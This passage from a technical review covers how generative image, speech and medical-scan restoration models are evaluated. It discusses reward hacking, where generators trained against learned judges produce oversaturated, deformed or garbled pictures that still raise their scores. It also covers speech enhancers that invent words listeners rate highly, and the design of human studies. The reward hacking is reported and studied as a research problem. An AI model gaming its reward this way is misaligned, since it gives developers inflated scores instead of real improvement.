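Different judges lead to different faults. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training on HPSv2 oversaturated the pictures, while training on another judge, UnifiedReward, made them unnaturally dark. Both scores rose as the pictures got worse, although the researchers assessed the decline by eye. Hong and colleagues trained the generator Janus-Pro on different rewards and found that each one mainly improved its own kind of score. Training on HPS made the colours more striking but the requested objects less accurate, and rewards based on object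 detection had roughly the opposite effect.

Hong and colleagues found deformed objects with every reward they tried. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of pictures in which people had marked one as free of artefacts and the other as faulty. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, ImageReward in 68% and MANIQA in 39%, so MANIQA usually preferred the faulty picture. If a judge doesn't penalise a fault such as a third arm, training on its scores doesn't push the generator to remove it.

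Wang, Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to arithmetic. The usual training method, called GRPO, converts the score $R_i$ of each picture in a group into an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Three nearly identical pictures with scores of 0.300, 0.301 and 0.302 get advantages of about -1.22, 0 and 1.22. Scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would give the same advantages. Training therefore reacts as strongly to a trivial difference, which may be an error by the judge, as to a large one.

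To fix this, they have a judge compare every pair in the group and score each picture by its share of wins. They report less reward hacking. But the arithmetic alone can't explain the improvement, because win shares of 0, 0.5 and 1 also give advantages of -1.22, 0 and 1.22. The method probably helps because pairwise comparisons are more reliable than separate scores when pictures are similar.

There is less evidence for video. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) warns that a model may stop following the prompt and instead generate what the judge scores highly, and proposes changing the weights of the rewards during training.

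Training against a judge does not always lead to reward hacking. *Z-Reward* (2026) describes a judge whose scores for prompt alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility rose during training. Professional annotators then compared pictures from before and after training without knowing which were which. The trained model had a net advantage of 41.3%, which normally means the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. Only this human comparison could establish that the higher scores reflected a real improvement.

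### Judging an enlargement by its input

RefReward-SR judges a super-resolution output by comparing it with the low-resolution input instead of looking at the output alone. The input is always available, and it contains no fine detail that the output has to reproduce exactly. The judge can therefore give full marks to a hedge whose leaves are in new places, but it should mark down one that has turned into fur.

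Song and colleagues made small inputs from 5,130 photographs and enlarged these inputs with eight models. Annotators saw an input with four candidates, which could include the original photograph, and ranked the candidates on two criteria: whether the details agreed with the input, and whether the objects looked natural and undistorted. About half the people who applied to be annotators failed the qualifying test. After filtering, the dataset had 4,699 ranked groups.

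The judge is a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL. It first writes down what is wrong with the candidate and where, and then gives a score. During training it scores each candidate several times, and the program estimates the probability that candidate $i$ beats candidate $j$:

$$p_k=\Phi\left(\frac{q_k(x_i)-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2+\gamma}}\right)$$

Here $q_k(x_i)$ is one of the scores for candidate $i$, $\mu_j$ is the average score of candidate $j$, $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are the variances of the repeated scores, and $\gamma$ is a small constant. $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the first candidate gets 4.0, the second averages 3.5 and both variances are 0.125, the probability is about 0.84. The judge's reward is then $\sqrt{0.84}$, or 0.92, if people preferred the first candidate, and $\sqrt{0.16}$,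 or 0.40, if they preferred the second.

Because many faults are small, the judge also scores crops that show individual objects. The final score is an average weighted by area, which limits how much a crop can change it. If the whole picture gets 4 and a face that covers a sixteenth of it gets 1, the final score is 3.8. Removing the crops lowered agreement with people only from 85.0% to 83.6%.

That 85.0% matches the agreement among annotators. When half the candidates came from two models new to the judge, it agreed with people 80.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% among annotators. This second test used the same 200 small inputs as the first, so it shows that the judge can handle new models but is weaker evidence that it can handle new scenes.

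Song and colleagues then used the judge, RefReward-SR, to train a super-resolution model, C-FLUX. They combined its score with LPIPS, to keep the output close to the original, and DeQA-Score, to discourage blur and noise. They did not rely on RefReward-SR to evaluate C-FLUX, because a model trained to raise a score will probably raise it whether or not its pictures improve, a risk they mention under the name reward hacking. They had also found that the standard metrics fail to capture people's preferences, so the remaining option was a human study.

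In that study, 15 volunteers saw the small input with two enlargements and picked the better one, for 20 pictures and five models. The new model won 72.7% of its comparisons and the original C-FLUX won 60.2%. DP²O-FLUX, a version of C-FLUX that other researchers had trained using existing quality metrics, won 67.1%. The volunteers therefore chose the new model more often than DP²O-FLUX, even though DP²O-FLUX had the better MUSIQ score on both test sets, at 72.42 against 71.70 on RealSR and 72.98 against 71.95 on DIV2K.

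The margin is small for a study of 20 pictures, and each percentage is an average over several opponents instead of a direct contest between the two. The volunteers used the same criteria as the annotators who had trained the judge, so the study is a fair test of whether the model exploited errors in the judge, but not of whether the criteria are right.

The researchers also retrained the model, leaving out one reward at a time. Without RefReward-SR, MUSIQ rose to 73.48, but they report twisted structures and distorted objects. Without LPIPS, MUSIQ rose further, to 74.55, but the outputs moved much further from the originals. Judged by MUSIQ alone, both versions would have looked like improvements.

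Like RQI, RefReward-SR can't check details that the small picture has lost. It can penalise a number plate that has turned into a grille, but not one with the wrong digits.

### Held-out judges, ensembles and fresh votes

The easiest protection against reward hacking is to evaluate a model with a judge that was not used to train it. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) did this with ImageReward after training on other judges. This works if the judges make different mistakes, but often they don't. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that training on one reward can raise another because both respond to aesthetics. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) trained a model for inpainting, the task of filling in missing parts of a picture. Training on HPSv2 raised its scores from HPSv2 and three other judges, yet the study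 concludes that reward hacking had undermined the training.

Held-out judges can also disagree with each other. Ban and colleagues trained Ideogram 4 with the Arena model and a second reward for following the prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the trained model's images over the original's in 40.1% of comparisons, but GPT-5.4 chose them in 57.9%. Without human votes, a researcher could report either number.

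Another approach is to train on several judges at once, so that a picture has to score well on all of them. Hong and colleagues found that combining HPS with an object detector gave steadier gains, but the pictures were still oversaturated and deformed. Adding ArtifactReward, which needs only about 200 example pictures, reduced the deformities. An ensemble can't correct a fault that none of its judges detect, so somebody has to notice the fault before building a judge for it.

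Ban and colleagues combined their preference model with checklists of yes-or-no questions about each prompt. They then examined 205 failures and found two recurring tricks. The generator added unrequested garbled text, and it drifted towards photographic realism when the prompt specified another style. They built a detector for each trick, and a picture that triggers one loses any positive preference score. Avoiding the trick earns no extra credit, since a bonus would give the generator something new to exploit. With the Arena model, Gemini preferred the trained FLUX.2 to the original in 63.5% of comparisons under this rule, compared with 52.6% when the detectors' outputs counted as another reward.

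The detectors changed which prompts the generator did well on but did not raise its overall win rate, which had been 64.2% without them. Averaging the weights of the two versions gave 66.0%. In public votes on Arena, the final FLUX.2 gained 69 Elo points over the original, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Ideogram 4, trained without the detectors, gained about 20 points, which corresponds to winning roughly 53%.

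Stopping training early is simpler and prevents the worst collapses. But developers need another measure of quality to know when to stop, and *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport* points out that stopping early doesn't remove the cause.

New human votes correct the judge itself. When Ban and colleagues trained their preference model on 10,000 votes and used it in the combined reward, Gemini preferred the resulting generator to the original in 53.7% of comparisons. That share rose to 60.7% with 100,000 votes, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all the votes. *HPSv3++* (2026) compares two versions of the generator Qwen-Image, one trained with an older judge and one with its successor. Twelve people compared pictures from 100 prompts and preferred the version trained with the successor 77.5% of the time.

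Votes also go out of date, because each round of training produces pictures unlike those that people have compared. *SoliReward* (2025) argues that a judge's accuracy on unfamiliar material predicts its usefulness better than its accuracy on familiar material does. Developers therefore have to keep collecting votes on the newest outputs, including those the judge rates highest. Even then, votes from people who haven't seen an original can't teach the judge which details are true.

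## When people prefer output that is wrong

People who rate outputs without access to the original can rank a wrong one first. This is easier to see in speech than in pictures, because researchers can compare the words in an output with the words the speaker said. The best-documented case comes from URGENT 2025, a competition in speech enhancement, which is the removal of noise and other damage from recordings.

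### How the competition tested speech

*Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which each team built one model to repair seven kinds of damage to speech recordings, including background noise, echo, wind and gaps left by lost data. The test set had 900 recordings, 150 in each of six languages, one of which, Japanese, was not in the training data. The organisers made half of the recordings by damaging speech themselves and took the other half from real situations.

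They used 14 measures, including a mean opinion score. For that score, paid online workers heard each output on its own, without the clean recording or the noisy input, and answered the question "How do you rate the overall quality of the following speech sample?" on a five-point scale.

PESQ, a full-reference metric, passes the output and the clean recording through a model of human hearing. It compares the results over time and converts the differences into a quality score, where higher is better.

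The third measure, Levenshtein phone similarity (LPS), concerns what was said. A speech recogniser writes down the individual speech sounds, or phones, in the output and in the clean recording. A program then counts the fewest edits that turn one list into the other:

$$\mathrm{LPS}=1-\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, missing and added phones, and $N$ is the number of phones in the clean recording. If a sentence has 20 phones and "ship" becomes "sheep", one phone differs and the score is 0.95. A change of pitch doesn't affect LPS as long as the recogniser outputs the same phones, but an error that produces a misleading word lowers the score no more than a harmless slip.

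### The best rating and the wrong words

For *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing*, Sach, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected eight ratings per recording in English, German, Chinese and Japanese. The table compares two of the speech enhancement systems with the unprocessed input. DNSMOS is the no-reference metric for speech.

| Measure | System 13 | System 1 | Noisy input |
|---|---|---|---|
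| Mean opinion score, four languages | 3.34 | 3.12 | 1.91 |
| Mean opinion score, English | 3.69 | 3.24 | 2.13 |
| DNSMOS | 3.13 | 2.90 | 1.90 |
| PESQ | 1.33 | 2.61 | 1.31 |
| Phone similarity | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

System 1, which ranked first overall, is a discriminative model, the speech counterpart of a regression-based one. System 13 is purely generative and uses latent diffusion and a vocoder, a network that produces the sound wave. English listeners rated system 13 highest. Across the four languages, only system 3 scored higher, at 3.39, and the confidence intervals of the two overlap.

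Saijo and colleagues ranked 22 entries, including the unprocessed noisy audio. System 13 came first on all three no-reference metrics, but last or second to last on all six metrics that compare the sound with the clean recording. It was also last for similarity to the original speaker's voice, behind even the unprocessed audio. Saijo and colleagues listened to its outputs and found that it occasionally invented speech, particularly in heavy noise. Some of its Japanese outputs resembled English or other European languages, which had dominated the training data.

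System 13's phone similarity of 0.58 is higher than the noisy input's 0.49, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the system recovered any speech. Noise causes errors in the phone recogniser, so people may have been able to understand the noisy input despite its low score. System 13 looks worse on character accuracy, a second content measure that compares a different recogniser's transcript with the true text.

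| Character accuracy | Noisy input | System 1 | System 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.3% | 79.2% | 68.0% |
| German | 76.8% | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| Chinese | 69.3% | 75.3% | 20.1% |
| Japanese | 74.5% | 75.1% | 36.8% |

In these four languages the recogniser did better on the untouched recordings than on system 13's output, while in French and Spanish it did about equally well on both. It recognised very little of system 13's Chinese, but listeners rated that output 3.33, compared with 3.16 for system 1.

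### What PESQ and the listeners each miss

PESQ also has a weakness with generative models. These produce a new sound wave, and the voice may be slightly higher or timed slightly differently than in the original. Listeners would hardly mind, but PESQ penalises these differences. It gave system 13 almost the same score as the noisy input, although listeners rated the two 1.43 points apart.

System 13 did change words and voices, so part of its low PESQ is justified. Systems 9 and 12 make a cleaner comparison because their phone similarity was nearly the same, at 0.65 and 0.64. System 9 had the lower PESQ, 1.95 against 2.37, but listeners clearly preferred it, by 3.14 to 2.78. Over the 13 systems in Sach and colleagues' table, the rank correlation between PESQ and the opinion scores is about -0.06. Leaving out system 13 raises it only to about 0.15.

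The listeners rated overall quality without being told what the speaker had said, so if "fifteen" became "fifty" in a clear and natural voice, they had no reason to lower their rating. Sach and colleagues conclude that ratings collected without a reference can fail to reflect hallucination, just as DNSMOS scores do, and they recommend publishing a measure of content alongside the ratings.

They also recommend native listeners, who are hard to guarantee online. For German, Chinese and Japanese, raters only had to be fluent, and the instructions were in the language they were rating. In the first round, 82.3% of the English ratings passed the reliability checks, compared with 62.8% for German, 41.1% for Chinese and 28.9% for Japanese. Some raters of the Chinese and Japanese outputs may not have understood the speech well enough to notice that it was nonsense.

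Poor language skills can't explain the whole result, though, because system 13's lead over system 1 was largest in English, at 0.45 points, compared with 0.17 in German and Chinese and 0.11 in Japanese. System 13's DNSMOS scores were about equal in all four languages, so its sound quality was probably similar. Listeners may have noticed some of the gibberish in Chinese and Japanese. In English the errors were fewer and probably more like real words, and even a native speaker can't detect such errors without knowing the original sentence.

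### Counting the words that people hear

A transcription test avoids the problem, because the researchers know the right answer. de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, asked 20 people to write down what they heard in clean, noisy and enhanced English recordings. They measured word accuracy as

$$\mathrm{WAcc}=\frac{C-I}{S+D+C}$$

where $C$ is the number of correct words and the other letters count errors as in LPS, but for words. In the table, SCOREQ is a no-reference quality metric on a five-point scale.

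| Recording | Words right (people) | SCOREQ | Phone similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.1% | 4.59 | – |
| Noisy | 85.6% | 1.91 | 0.59 |
| NCSN++M (trained on squared error) | 81.2% | 2.80 | 0.83 |
| StoRM (hybrid) | 76.7% | 3.17 | 0.75 |
| SGMSE+ (diffusion) | 69.0% | 3.46 | 0.70 |

Among the enhanced versions, SGMSE+ had the best predicted quality and the worst word accuracy. But all five models in the study made the speech harder to transcribe, including those that don't generate anything new. So some of the errors were probably not hallucinations, because a model can also erase a faint consonant along with the noise. The models were also trained on a different dataset from the one used in the test, which may have worsened their results.

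The last column confirms that phone similarity underrates noisy speech. People understood the noisy recordings best after the clean ones, but the phone recogniser did worst on them. QuartzNet, an older word recogniser, also did worse on the noisy recordings than on any model's output. The newer Parakeet and Whisper did better on the noisy recordings than on any model's output, as people did. However, Parakeet got 95.0% of the noisy words right, more than the human listeners did, partly by using context. A recogniser this good at using context may transcribe a word correctly even where the enhancement has spoiled it.

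*PASE* (Rong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes linguistic hallucination, which changes the words, from acoustic hallucination, which changes the voice, and tests several models on 1,000 noisy English clips. Adobe's commercial enhancer scored highest on UTMOS, a no-reference metric, at 4.09, above the 3.26 for the clean recordings. But a speech recogniser made errors on 21.3% of the words in Adobe's output, compared with 14.4% in the noisy input.

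Their own generative model, PASE, brought the word error down to 7.5% with a UTMOS of 3.09. It starts from WavLM, a network that has learned to fill in hidden stretches of speech, and with that some of the patterns in which sounds follow one another. In a simpler version of the model, starting from random weights instead raised the word error from 7.6% to 38.6%. So generative enhancement doesn't have to lose words, but whether it does depends heavily on what the model has already learned about speech.

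It also depends on the noise. *A Comparison of Generative and Discriminative Methods for Speech Enhancement* (Shetu, Habets and Brendel, 2026) tested GAN-based and diffusion-based models at fixed signal-to-noise ratios. At 0 decibels the speech and noise are equally strong, and at -7 the noise has five times the power of the speech. The table shows the word error of a Whisper recogniser.

| Recording | -7 to -4 dB | -3 to 0 dB |
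|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 89% | 39% |
| DisCoGAN (GAN) | 39% | 26% |
| BBED (diffusion) | 43% | 39% |
| GALDSE (diffusion) | 62% | 32% |

Shetu and colleagues tested six models, and none did worse than the noisy input. Phone similarity rose to between 0.81 and 0.92. The researchers conclude that the models hallucinate little in this range of noise levels. Below -7 decibels, the scores fell sharply and the output contained sounds that were not in the clean speech.

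This seems to contradict the transcription test, where enhancement reduced accuracy at noise levels between -2.5 and 10 decibels. The choice of recogniser doesn't explain the difference, since accuracy also fell with Whisper in that test. Shetu and colleagues trained their models on about 1,000 hours of speech with similarly heavy noise, which probably helped. Their noisy inputs were also much harder to understand, so the models had more room to improve the speech and less intelligible speech to damage. Neither result alone shows how often a deployed product changes words.

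Several groups have looked for a check that works without a clean recording. In *Are These Even Words?*, de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2025) had a diffusion model produce fluent gibberish, and found that two automatic quality predictors could hardly distinguish it from real speech. They then tried language models, which estimate how probable each word or sound is after the ones before it. The score for a sequence of $T$ items is

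$$\mathcal L=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

If the model gives items a geometric mean probability of 0.5, the score is about 0.7, and if the mean is 0.01, the score is about 4.6. In a transcription test on speech generated from silent videos of people talking, the best such score had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the word errors people made, compared with 0.02 for the quality predictor DistillMOS. The method worked better when its input came from a weak speech recogniser, because a strong one turned the gibberish into sensible text.

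A language model can give "fifty" and "fifteen" similar probabilities, so this method finds nonsense but misses plausible errors. *Confidence-based Filtering for Speech Dataset Curation with Generative Speech Enhancement* (2026) instead uses the enhancement model's confidence, though this can also be high when the output is wrong. One of the paper's examples has meaningless sounds in what should be silence but still gets a UTMOS of 4.01.

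*AuraSE* (2026) shows that a quality score may reveal little about content. Giving the model the true transcript as an extra input cut word error from 12.5% to 7.7% but raised predicted overall quality only from 3.19 to 3.21. *AuraSE* told its listeners to compare each output with the noisy input and to treat changed meaning as a hallucination. *StuPASE* (2026) ran separate listening tests for quality and for similarity to the speaker.

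### Planted errors in brain scans

Pictures have no transcript to check against, so it is harder to count the details a model has invented. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) therefore planted the errors themselves. They took 1,450 brain MRI images, degraded them to imitate a cheaper scanner, and restored each one three times with a diffusion model. One restoration was ordinary. In the other two, the program pushed one to three small patches away from the original image while the diffusion model kept the picture realistic.

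The two altered versions contain different kinds of error. An intrinsic hallucination, such as a number plate that turns into a grille, contradicts the input, so degrading the output again would not reproduce the picture the model received. An extrinsic hallucination, such as a wrong digit too small to survive the shrinking, is consistent with the input but still wrong.

The planted errors were hard to see. Two experts shown a mixture of altered and ordinary restorations identified them correctly only 50.5% of the time. Experts disagreed about real errors too. When two of them marked hallucinated regions in 50 images, their Cohen's kappa was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement.

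The table shows how well common metrics separated images with and without errors. Each value is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a metric gives a randomly chosen image with an error a worse score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5. For the last column, the researchers hand-labelled 300 outputs of ordinary restoration models.

| Metric | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Real outputs |
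|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| MS-SSIM (SSIM at several scales) | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| DISTS | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| SHAFE (with DINOv3) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

LPIPS and DISTS, which had outperformed PSNR in many tests of appearance, performed practically at chance. The main problem is averaging. Each patch was 16 to 24 pixels wide in a 256-by-256 image, so even three covered less than 3% of the picture, and small differences everywhere else could outweigh them. A missing reference can't be the reason, because all these metrics had the true original to compare with.

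Kim and colleagues designed SHAFE to reduce this effect. It blurs both images slightly, compares neural network features patch by patch, and gives the largest differences the most weight:

$$\mathrm{SHAFE}=\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\delta_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\delta_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the difference in patch $i$, and a smaller $\tau$ puts more weight on the worst patches. Suppose 99 patches have a difference of 0.1 and one has 0.9. The plain average is 0.108, barely above the 0.1 it would be without the bad patch. With $\tau=0.1$, SHAFE is 0.87.

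The test is hard in some respects. The figures appear to pool all the scans, so a metric could fail because some brains are harder to restore than others, even if it would have detected the error when comparing two versions of the same scan. The ordinary restorations may also contain mistakes. SHAFE's developers built it on this dataset. The real outputs are better evidence for SHAFE, although the low agreement between experts suggests that their labels are uncertain.

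A detector that sees only the input and the output had an area under the curve of 0.91 for intrinsic errors and 0.77 for extrinsic ones. The 0.77 is surprising because an extrinsic error fits the input by definition. The detector may have learned what normal brains look like or picked up traces of how the errors were made. On real outputs it reached 0.73.

### Why realism adds uncertainty

The theory of perception and distortion explains why a realistic output tends to have a larger error. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, asked how unpredictable that error is. They measure the spread of the possible originals $X$, given the input $Y$, by the entropy power

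$$N(X\mid Y)=\frac{1}{2\pi e}\,e^{\frac{2}{d}h(X\mid Y)}$$

where $h$ is the entropy and $d$ is the number of values in the image. For a single normally distributed value, the entropy power is just the variance. They call $N(X\mid Y)$ the inherent uncertainty of the task, because no model can remove it. The least uncertainty that a model can have at perceptual distance $P$ is

$$U(P)=\min_{p_{\hat X\mid Y}} N(\hat X-X\mid Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(X,\hat X\mid Y)\le P$$

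The divergence $D$ here is stricter than the one in Blau and Michaeli's theory. It compares the outputs with the possible originals separately for each input and then averages the results, so $P=0$ requires posterior sampling.

A model without randomness has an uncertainty of exactly $N(X\mid Y)$, because subtracting a fixed output from $X$ doesn't change its spread. At $P=0$, the output and the true original are independent draws from the same distribution. The entropy power of their difference is at least the sum of their individual entropy powers (the entropy power inequality), so the uncertainty is at least twice the inherent uncertainty $N(X\mid Y)$.

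For the values in between, Cohen and colleagues chose the Rényi divergence of order 1/2, a relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and proved that

$$\eta(P)\,N(X\mid Y)\le U(P)\le\eta(P)\,N(X_G\mid Y)$$

$$\eta(P)=2e^{2P/d}-\sqrt{\big(2e^{2P/d}-1\big)^2-1}$$

where $X_G$ is a normally distributed variable with the same covariance as $X$. The factor $\eta$ is 2 at $P=0$ and approaches 1 as $P$ grows. It falls quickly at first. A divergence of 0.05 per value already lowers it to about 1.53, so the last step towards perfect realism is again the most expensive. If $X$ is far from normal, the two bounds may be far apart and the theorem fixes the true curve only loosely.

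In the earlier example with $Y=X+N$, the inherent uncertainty is 0.5 and the posterior sample has an uncertainty of 1.0. But $Y/\sqrt2$ also has exactly the same overall distribution as the originals, so a viewer who never sees the input couldn't tell its outputs from real ones. Its uncertainty is still 0.5 because it contains no added randomness. Realism is therefore certain to double the uncertainty only under the stricter definition, which requires outputs to match the full range of possible originals for every input.

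Entropy also measures how scattered the errors are, not how large they are. A model that added the same false window to every house would have no extra uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues treat uncertainty as a measure of hallucination, but the theorem doesn't count invented details. It shows that a model which picks one sharp picture out of many possible ones risks being wrong, and that this risk isn't visible in its output.

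Their experiments fit the theory. None of the super-resolution models they tested, from EDSR to latent diffusion, combined low uncertainty with high perceptual quality, and near the limit a small gain in quality came with a large rise in uncertainty. They measured quality with no-reference metrics such as Q-Align. They estimated an upper bound on the uncertainty from the covariance of the errors, since nobody can accurately measure the entropy of whole images.

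### Scans that look right

A model's guess at missing detail rarely matters in a holiday photograph, but it can change the diagnosis in a medical scan. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, by Kc, Zeng and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2026), shows a CT scan that a GAN-based model enlarged fourfold. The enlarged scan contains two loops of bowel where the patient has one, and a spot that resembles plaque. Doctors can usually recognise older kinds of artefact, such as streaks from a metal implant, but the extra loop looks like normal anatomy. Only a comparison with the full-resolution scan reveals the error.

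Their method automates this comparison. A program slides a window over the restored scan and its reference, splits each patch into coarser and finer detail, and measures how strongly the two agree at each level. If they stop agreeing at too coarse a level, the program marks the patch for an expert to check. Developers can set that limit using examples that experts have confirmed as hallucinations. Because the method needs a full-quality reference, it can test a model before hospitals use it but can't check a new patient's scan.

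Doctors' impressions are an obvious alternative, but they also have limits. In *A cross-modal generative model for incomplete and degraded prostate MRI* (2026), radiologists rated 1,000 cases on a five-point scale without knowing which images were real.

| Question | Real scans | Generated by MSCNet |
|---|---|---|
| Overall image quality | 4.71 | 4.32 |
| Anatomical fidelity | 4.67 | 4.29 |
| Visibility of lesions | 4.46 | 4.07 |
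| Diagnostic confidence | 4.76 | 4.38 |

The generated scans did well, but the gap is 0.38 or 0.39 on every question. The model may degrade every rated quality equally, or the radiologists' general impression of an image may have influenced all their answers. Radiologists can also be confident in a wrong diagnosis.

A task-based test measures whether someone can still do the job with the image. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) describes a study in which expert readers outlined lesions on denoised scans and on better scans made with a higher dose. The Dice coefficient measures how well two outlines $A$ and $B$ agree:

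$$\mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 90 pixels have a Dice coefficient of 0.9. An invented lesion lowers the coefficient because its outline has no counterpart in the better scan.

In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of test with the usual metrics for generated images. They blurred the edges of tumours in real brain scans, which could mislead a surgeon about where a tumour ends, and used an existing network to outline the tumours. The estimated Dice coefficient fell from 0.948 to 0.845 at the strongest blur. FID and nearly all the other metrics hardly changed, because the rest of each scan was intact.

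They also generated scans of the brain's blood vessels with three kinds of model. A GAN did better on several distance metrics than a variational autoencoder, which tends to produce smoother pictures. But the GAN's scans were less useful for the outlining task, scoring 0.67 against the autoencoder's 0.86. A diffusion-based model did best on that task, at 0.91.

Generated scans have no correct outline, so Deo and colleagues trained another network to predict the Dice coefficient from each image and its outline. The scores are therefore estimates of how well software can outline blood vessels in the scans, and a scan that scores well can still mislead a doctor who is looking for something else. The score stayed at about 0.91 when the researchers gave brain tissue a physically implausible contrast, and it barely changed when they removed every scan with the rarest arrangement of a particular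 artery.

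## How to design a human study that answers the right question

Researchers need to decide what choice their study should inform before they recruit anyone. The material people see, the question they answer, the form of their answer, and which people and pictures are included can each change which model wins.

### What people see and what they answer

People who see only the output can judge its looks, but to check its content they need the input or, for fine detail, the original. *Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* showed participants both and asked for one combined answer, to measure faithfulness and quality together. Each comparison set the paper's model, RAESR, against one of four competing models.

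| Rival | Votes for RAESR | Votes for the rival | Undecided | RAESR's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-HAT-GAN | 163 | 26 | 26 | 86.2% |
| DiffBIR | 133 | 55 | 30 | 70.7% |
| SUPIR | 109 | 80 | 22 | 57.7% |
| TSD-SR | 101 | 91 | 27 | 52.6% |

One combined answer suits a choice in which both qualities matter, but it doesn't show why a model won. The researchers say that GAN-based models such as Real-HAT-GAN produce blurred outputs and that diffusion-based models such as SUPIR hallucinate. RAESR may have beaten Real-HAT-GAN by looking sharper and SUPIR by matching the scene better, or it may have won both comparisons on looks alone.

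*Recovering What Matters, Transferring Only What Is Reliable* avoids this problem by asking about preference and fidelity separately. Twenty people compared the new model with three rivals on 40 pictures and gave 600 answers to each question. The model won 84.2% of the answers on preference and 89.3% on fidelity. If you match the two sets of answers picture by picture, only 15.8% can go against the model on preference and 10.7% on fidelity, so at least 73.5% must favour it on both. This overlap is much less certain when the results are closer. A model that won 60% on each question could have won on both in as few as 20% of cases, so a study with results like that should publish the overlap.

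Participants in that study saw the guide image, though, so they may have preferred a restoration for how well its details matched the guide as well as for how it looked.

*StuPASE* tested speech quality and voice similarity separately. Native English speakers heard enhanced versions of 70 very noisy recordings. In one test, they rated the quality of each version without hearing the clean recording. In the other, they compared the voice with the clean recording, on a scale from "completely different" (1) to "identical" (5). The StuPASE model scored 4.19 for quality and 3.98 for similarity, while its closest rival, SenSE, scored 3.59 and 3.68. Both models scored 0.68 on an automatic measure of speaker similarity, calculated on the larger test set from which the recordings came.

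The StuPASE paper interprets its results to mean that the system's advantages are more noticeable to human listeners. Listeners may also have rated a voice as more similar because the recording sounded cleaner. A researcher could test this by adding an excellent recording of the wrong speaker and a poor recording of the right one. If listeners rated the wrong speaker as more similar, their similarity scores would partly measure sound quality.

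Neither listening test measured whether the words in the output were correct. The researchers checked this with a speech recogniser, which made errors on 11.6% of the words in StuPASE's output and 12.7% in SenSE's.

### Ratings or choices

Kukuzei and colleagues tried three kinds of question on the same 50 super-resolution outputs (five versions of each of ten originals) before collecting ratings for the rest of DISRQAD. In the first test, people picked the better of two versions. In the second, they rated an output beside its original, on a scale from "very poor quality compared to the reference" to "better than the reference". In the third, they rated the output alone. Every pair and every rated picture received at least 20 judgements.

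Five versions make ten pairs, so the choices took at least 2,000 judgements, while each set of ratings took only 1,000. Choices are also less useful for a large dataset if people compare only versions of the same scene. The scores then show which version of the lemon or the street is best, but not whether the best lemon looks better than the best street. Ratings allow that comparison because they put both on one scale.

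Kukuzei and colleagues chose output-only ratings because these agreed more closely with the choices. To measure agreement, they fitted a curve for each original,

$$z=a\,x^{b}+c$$

where $x$ is an output's average rating and $z$ its score from the choices. But each curve had three adjustable numbers and only five points to fit, so a close fit is weak evidence. The description of the choice test also doesn't mention showing the original. If people chose without it, one would expect their choices to agree better with ratings that also ignored it. Kukuzei and colleagues say themselves that the small pilot doesn't establish that output-only ratings are better in general. It supports them as a cheaper substitute for asking which version looks better.

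Asking people to choose between two versions works well when the versions are close in quality, because people notice small differences side by side that they would miss in separate ratings. But their choices can't show whether either version is good enough to use, since one restoration of a face can beat another even when both are grotesque.

### How votes become Elo scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train preference models, can turn a large set of choices into a ranking of generators. On the Elo scale that PIPAL used, the gap between the scores of generators $i$ and $j$ is

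$$R_i-R_j=400\log_{10}\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that people choose $i$ over $j$. A generator that wins 70% of the time has odds of 7 to 3. The logarithm of 7/3 is about 0.368, so the gap is about 147 points. A win rate of 55% corresponds to 35 points and one of 90% to 382. Because only gaps have a meaning, leaderboards fix one generator at an arbitrary value.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. With those scores, each generator's expected number of wins against the opponents it faced equals its actual number. PIPAL used Elo, the chess method of updating scores after every vote, so its results depend slightly on the order of the votes. Fitting all the votes at once removes that dependence. *GenAI Arena* (2024), which describes a voting site for generated images and video, warns that an imbalance between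 easy and hard games can bias Elo scores. Fitting all the votes together reduces this bias by accounting for each opponent's strength, but the correction is less accurate if the model describes the votes poorly.

The rating model represents each generator with a single score, which may not fit every pair. Suppose A beats B in 70% of votes, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 60%, with equal numbers of votes for each pair. This could happen if C's deformed hands were obvious next to B's correct ones but not next to A's, which were also deformed. The fitted scores would put A about 46 points above C, which corresponds to A winning 57% of their contests, although C won 60%. The direct votes between A and C would be a better guide for someone choosing between them.

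### Removing careless answers but keeping disagreement

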